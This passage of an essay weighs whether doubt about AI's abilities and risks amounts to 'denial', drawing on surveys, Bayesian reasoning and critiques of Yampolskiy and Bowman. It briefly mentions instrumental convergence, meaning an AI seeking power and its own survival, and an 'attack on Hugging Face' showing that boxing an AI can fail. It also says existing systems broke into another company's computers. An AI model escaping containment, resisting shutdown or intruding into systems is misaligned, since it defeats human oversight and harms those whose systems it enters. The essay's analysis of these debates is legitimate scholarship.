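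A person who feels threatened may also avoid AI for reasons that have nothing to do with its abilities. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a test manager who declined to try more advanced AI at work. She thought that if something went wrong, the consequences would be worse for her than for colleagues in other roles, because "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". Her refusal alone might look like denial to an outsider, but it was a reasonable judgement about the risk to her job.

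*Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) treats the fear of losing expertise and the fear of losing status as separate kinds of threat. These fears could well lead to different behaviour. A programmer who fears forgetting how to write code may refuse AI's help to stay in practice, while freely admitting that it writes good code. One who fears losing standing among colleagues has more reason to tell them that the code is bad. Only the second programmer fits the accusation of denial, so a survey that just asks people whether AI threatens them would mix the two.

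### Reasons that speakers give on a podcast

Experiments with students and designers may not tell us much about the well-known people who argue over AI in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied what guests had said about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to turn each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and to classify each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones on the same subject and looked for the earliest premises on which the two sides disagreed.

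In the September 2026 version, disagreements about human extinction began with a forecast 15 percentage points more often than expected from forecasts' share of all premises. They began with a claim about causes 11.5 points more often than expected, and with a value judgement 5.4 points less often. In arguments about jobs, forecasts were over-represented by 29 points. So the two sides mostly seem to want similar things and to disagree about what AI will do. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests that the models summarised the guests fairly.

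Each side occasionally explains the other's position by its motives. In six of the 115 pessimistic chains about extinction in the study's catalogue, complacency and denial cause delays in making AI safe. One of 101 optimistic chains attributes the warnings to status anxiety, on the grounds that prominent men in science are used to being the smartest people around, feel their identity threatened by a cleverer machine, and therefore want to suppress it.

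These counts probably understate how common such remarks are, because people are more likely to give reasons in a long, friendly interview than in a quarrel on social media. The study also cannot show why a guest finds one forecast more convincing than another. Truong and colleagues say they make no claim about where the differences come from, so a neatly stated premise may still stem from fear.

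Rosenberg and the guest both start from status anxiety, but Rosenberg thinks it makes people belittle AI's abilities, while the guest thinks it makes them exaggerate its danger. They could both be right, about different people. But if the same feeling can lead to either mistake, knowing that someone has it does not tell us which mistake they have made.

### How much a biased opinion is worth

Even if researchers proved that fear had caused a belief, the belief might still be true. A man who is terrified of flying may be right that a particular aircraft has a faulty engine. Knowing about his fear should change only how much weight we give to his word, and Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, expresses this exactly. Suppose that somebody says AI is overhyped. Then

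odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if AI is overhyped) / P(statement if it is not).

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. If a columnist would call AI overhyped with probability 0.9 whether or not it is overhyped, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1. Her statement is no evidence either way, so readers should not change their opinion, and they should not conclude that AI must be better than she says. If another columnist would say the same thing with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, the ratio is 4. A reader who began with even odds should now think there is an 80 per cent chance that AI is overhyped.

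Most biased people fall somewhere between these two cases and the columnist who can never be moved. An illustrator who resents AI, for example, might call it overhyped with probability 0.95 if it were and 0.70 if it were not. He is then only about 1.4 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, so hearing it should raise a reader's confidence that AI is overhyped from 50 per cent to 58. But he would admit that AI is as good as people say with probability 0.30 if that were true and only 0.05 if it were false. The admission is six times as likely when it is true, so a reader who began at 50 per cent should now be 86 per cent sure that AI is not overhyped.

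An admission that goes against a person's feelings is therefore much stronger evidence than a complaint that fits them. The Fields medallists' admission that AI can solve major problems is one example. Likewise, when people have a financial interest in AI, their admissions of failure deserve more weight than their boasts.

All of this concerns opinions that a reader has to take on trust. If the illustrator publishes 50 drawings that an AI system got wrong, along with his instructions, anyone can give the system the same instructions and look at the results, which do not depend on his feelings about it.

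## How AI researchers have judged scepticism

A few researchers have studied doubt about AI, and most of them think the doubters are wrong. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He adapted the wording from accounts of climate change denial, where the scientific consensus is easy to look up, but the definition works for AI only if there is a consensus on AI risk.

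### Denial measured against a consensus

Yampolskiy lists six types of sceptic. Some have no training in AI. Others are AI researchers who have never worked on safety, and he compares them to a cement expert deciding where a building's emergency exits should go. Professional sceptics belong to organisations that question everything. Some have not read the literature, others have met only weak versions of the arguments, and the rest have money, careers or self-esteem at stake.

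He calls sceptics smart and ethical, but every type of sceptic on his list has some flaw. He has no category for someone who has read the best arguments, has nothing to gain and still disagrees. He seems to think such people are rare, since he writes that "a sharp mind" would find it difficult to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

If AI researchers outside safety are the wrong experts, the consensus is mainly among safety researchers, many of whom joined the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. Yampolskiy concedes that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, and says this is why AI safety began outside universities. He replies that a vote cannot settle facts, and that most geologists once rejected continental drift. That is true, but it undermines his definition, because if the majority can be wrong, contradicting it is not enough to make someone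 a denier.

A community can also reach agreement by losing the people who disagree. Vemir Michael Ambartsoumean, who wrote a longer survey of AI risk scepticism with Yampolskiy in 2023, cites this problem. Suppose 1,000 people start reading a five-step argument, and at each step a fifth of the remaining readers give up because it doesn't convince them. The number of readers falls to 800, 640, 512, 410 and finally 328. Those who remain can truthfully tell any doubter that four out of five people who considered the same objection rejected it, even though two-thirds of the original readers found some step unconvincing.

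The 2023 survey drops the consensus from the definition. A denialist is now someone who dismisses the idea that AI is dangerous, and a sceptic is someone who accepts some danger but doubts how great it is. This definition is easier to apply, but it counts as a denialist anyone who concludes, however carefully, that a danger does not exist. The survey also blurs the distinction by the end, when Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy urge people to call out AI risk scepticism, where Yampolskiy had written "denialism" in 2021. They promise at the start to reveal the critics' motivations implicitly, but later write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

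Yampolskiy acknowledges that he has a stake in the dispute, since he would benefit if AI safety flourished as a field and, as a human being, if humanity survived. He suggests that scientists from other disciplines could act as an impartial jury on the evidence. This would be fairer than counting the opinions of people who chose a side long ago, but it is somewhat at odds with his complaint about non-experts.

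### Objections to AI risk and the replies

Yampolskiy sorts the objections themselves into six classes. The table gives one example of each.

| Class | Objection | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far away to worry about | Making it safe may take even longer |
| Technical | We can always turn it off | Computer viruses are crude malicious AI, and people cannot simply turn those off |
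| AI safety | Nobody can do safety research before superintelligence exists | Researchers have already published a good deal of it |
| Ethical | A malicious AI is no worse than a malicious human | A more capable attacker does more harm and is harder to defeat |
| Biased | Many safety researchers do not write code | People can understand the danger of a pandemic without working in a laboratory |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent problems | Laws against hacking, viruses and spam have worked poorly |

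The reply about code is sound, because an argument's merit does not depend on whether the person making it can program. A virus is hard to turn off because it has copied itself onto many machines, so the comparison with viruses fits an AI that has already spread but not one confined to a single data centre. The reply about safety research shows that people have written papers on the subject, but not that their methods will work on a system nobody has built.

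One further reply proves too much. Yampolskiy tells people who think superintelligence almost impossible that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against them. But for any probability p greater than zero,

p × ∞ = ∞,

so the same sum would justify stopping AI in case it destroys everything and hurrying it along in case it saves everything. By 2023 Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy were comparing such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that infinite stakes make it prudent to believe in God, and admitting that it was weak.

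Their survey groups the objections by the mistake each supposedly involves, which assumes from the outset that every objection is mistaken. Sometimes the survey makes a good case against them. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, argued that fears of AI rest on a false analogy with human nature, since computers have no emotions. The survey quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström's answer that a heat-seeking missile feels no aggression either. But the survey also faults sceptics for predicting AI's future from the history of other technologies. It argues that AI is improving exponentially, but expecting that improvement to continue also means predicting the future from the past.

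Shermer also points out that a catastrophe would require a long chain of events, and that it would not happen if any link failed. With five links, each 60 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call the argument incorrect because AI already does harm, but that does not answer it. They could have given a better answer by saying that several different chains might end in catastrophe, so the total risk is higher than that of any one chain, and that 8 per cent is a large risk when human survival is at stake.

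Stuart Russell, who imagined the coffee-fetching robot in his debate with LeCun, sorts the objections more simply. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that Yampolskiy quotes, he describes how technical audiences respond when they first hear about AI risk:

- Denial. They say the problem cannot be real. One example is the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world.
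- Deflection. They accept that the problem is real but say that nobody can solve it, that other things matter more, or that it is best not to mention it.
- Instant solutions. They ask why engineers can't just do some simple thing, such as putting the AI in a box.

Russell thinks some of the reasons people give are wishful thinking but others are "more substantial", and he does not use "denial" as a diagnosis. He also thinks some of the instant solutions come close to identifying the real difficulty. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that confining an AI in a box can fail. Deflection resembles Cohen's implicatory denial, but a person who puts war or poverty first may have compared the dangers and reached a different conclusion.

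### Old failures reported as current ones

People can also underrate AI because they trust outdated research. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) examined how this happens in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Bowman was then at New York University and later joined Anthropic.

His main example concerns a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang published a simple program that altered the passages in ways that fooled the best systems but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary passages and 39 on the harder set of altered ones. By 2019 a newer system scored 89 and 69, so the shortfall from 100 on the altered passages had fallen by about half. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current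 deep learning systems", and other researchers did the same.

Slow publication makes this worse. In a small random sample of ten 2021 conference papers on the weaknesses of language models, Bowman found none that covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model that researchers could have studied in much the same way scored 96 per cent. Somebody who reviews the literature will find the successes of the latest systems next to the failures of older ones, and may conclude that the successes are not real.

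Some tests contain only questions that a particular model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 950 out of 1,000 questions correctly. On a test of the other 50 it scores zero, while a much worse model that happens to get 20 of them right scores 40 per cent. Such a test can expose weaknesses, but the score does not measure ability. Bowman criticises the "stochastic parrots" paper for relying on results from a related kind of test when it argues that language models have no understanding. He admits that the filtering in that case used weak models, which avoids the guaranteed zero but can still distort the scores.

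He also thinks researchers misuse Bender's argument that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. He accepts the argument under some definitions of "meaning", but points out that it can't be used to predict how well a system will translate or answer questions, as others have tried to do.

Bowman thinks underclaiming makes researchers less credible when they warn about present harms, such as bias in software that screens job applications. He also fears that governments will not prepare for powerful systems if experts keep telling them current ones hardly work. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state which model failed, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

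Diethelm and McKee would call some of this selectivity, but Bowman blames careless writing and a reaction against hype, though he considers hype a serious problem too. A researcher who cites an old failure may not have checked for a newer result.

### How many researchers fear extinction

AI researchers' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites 99 per cent from Yampolskiy and less than 1 per cent from LeCun. Surveys can show where other researchers fall between these two estimates.

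The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. Grace, Stewart and colleagues analysed the answers of the 2,778 who took part in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked each participant one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

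| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The answers are also inconsistent, because respondents gave a higher figure for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. Different people answered each question, but AI Impacts assigned them at random. The 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Respondents were probably reacting to the words "inability to control".

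Wording may matter even more. In a 2023 experiment, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticism of the survey, Katja Grace replies that only one experiment has found this effect, and that a researcher who meant 0.0001 per cent would type 0 or 1, not 5.

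Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. If many sceptics did as he did, the results would exaggerate researchers' fears. About 15 per cent of those invited answered. Suppose half of them put the risk at 5 per cent or more, but only 40 per cent of the people who stayed away would have done so. The share among everyone invited would then be

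0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40 = 41.5 per cent,

and the true median would be below 5 per cent.

AI Impacts took precautions against this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the group paid people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They had no obvious reason to join a survey to spread alarm. Some bias may remain, but the figure does not depend on a few committed activists.

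*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a very different, strongly self-selected sample: the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent. Slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

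Grace calls the answers rough guesses, so the 5 per cent figure is not a measurement of the risk. Grace also admits that respondents may have had in mind severe disempowerment more than literal extinction. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which refutes the claim that hardly anyone who works on AI is worried. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, but they did not agree on whether AI should progress faster or slower.

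### Whether doubters know the arguments

Yampolskiy thinks education is the only remedy for denial of AI risk. Field partly tested that idea by emailing 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, of whom 111 replied. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with statements drawn from earlier interviews with AI researchers.

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Opinion was also divided on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35 per cent agreed) and on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself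 (51 per cent agreed).

Many respondents did not know the arguments well. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek things such as power and its own survival. Russell's coffee robot is one example. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

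The link is weak, however. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. The cause may also run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The few safety researchers in Field's survey came mostly from an AI safety fellowship programme. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

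Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned people to read a passage by Russell, one of two other warnings, or a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The result does not support the idea that hearing the argument is enough to persuade doubters, but the reading took only five minutes, so Yampolskiy could still be right about a longer course of study.

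### Agreement about the present, disagreement about dates

Researchers come closest to a consensus on what AI can do now. More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026. The report described rapid progress in mathematics, programming and independent work, but also failures at some tasks that look simple. It said that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Because Bengio is a prominent voice for caution, the report is more persuasive for acknowledging this disagreement.

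In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic compared August polls of its own staff and of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Anthropic's staff see models before anyone else does, which may make their forecasts better informed, but they also chose to work there and profit if the company succeeds.

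Academic researchers have been much more doubtful. In a survey of 475 people for a report that the AAAI published in March 2025, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 79 per cent thought the public perception of AI's abilities did not match reality. In Field's survey, only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence. These surveys predate the results of 2026, and many respondents may have changed their minds since. But when Mounk and Rosenberg wrote about AI denialism in 2025, most of the researchers surveyed shared many of the sceptics' doubts about scaling.

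Forecasts of dates depend heavily on the question asked. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It had asked when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The assumption makes these dates earlier. If an expert who answers 2050 sees a 20 per cent chance that it will not happen by 2100, she gives it a 40 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.8) of happening by 2050, rather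 than 50 per cent. The institute polled respondents in April and May, before the run of mathematical results that began with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in late May.

Such results are easy to misreport. The institute also runs an expert panel called LEAP, and according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected a report on the panel's forecasts in November 2025. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23 per cent. The report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23 per cent if every panellist were certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest would choose something else.

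People who worry about AI can still forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is a reason to listen to their forecasts about the next year's models, but it is little evidence about extinction, because nobody can practise forecasting that.

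### Where the word "denial" is justified

Diethelm and McKee's five marks of denialism appear on both sides of the dispute. Sceptics used a conspiracy theory when they called the attack on Hugging Face a marketing stunt, and David Sacks came close to one when he suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation was orchestrated. Bowman documents researchers using evidence selectively, and the calculator argument that Russell cites is false logic. People who accuse sceptics of denial also misrepresent them when they attribute different people's views to a single "sceptic".

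Both sides also set impossible expectations. A sceptic who wants proof that superintelligence would cause extinction is asking for an experiment that nobody could survive. Yampolskiy says developers must prove that their AI is safe. But he also writes that the best anyone can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", so by his own account developers cannot meet his standard.

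Reliance on fake experts, a mark of denialism, hardly applies to AI forecasts, because LeCun and Marcus have real expertise and no one has established what AI will do in 2035. Yampolskiy's category of "wrong experts" would disqualify most of the field.

The marks amount to denialism only when someone uses them against a well-founded consensus, and the four claims about AI differ in whether such a consensus supports them. The accusation can be justified when it concerns what AI can do now on particular tasks. By December 2026, a person who had seen the checks on the Riemann proof and still insisted that AI cannot prove new theorems would be rejecting an established fact. The person would also have to half-know that fact to be in denial in Cohen's strict sense. Someone who made the same claim after reading only a paper about BERT would just be out of date.

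Researchers' predictions of what AI will soon do differ by decades, so there is no consensus to deny. There is also no consensus on its effect on the economy as a whole, where good studies found more code but little increase in finished software. Someone who doubts that AI will transform productivity is making a forecast, although ignoring the extra code would be minimisation.

Present harms and the risk of extinction have to be considered separately. Existing systems have already given voters wrong information and broken into another company's computers, so "denial" can fit a person who knows this and insists that AI harms nobody. The word does not fit someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, since half of the researchers in the largest of these surveys put the probability at 5 per cent or less. But a person who has seen that survey and still says that no serious researcher worries about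 extinction is denying a fact about researchers, however likely or unlikely extinction is.
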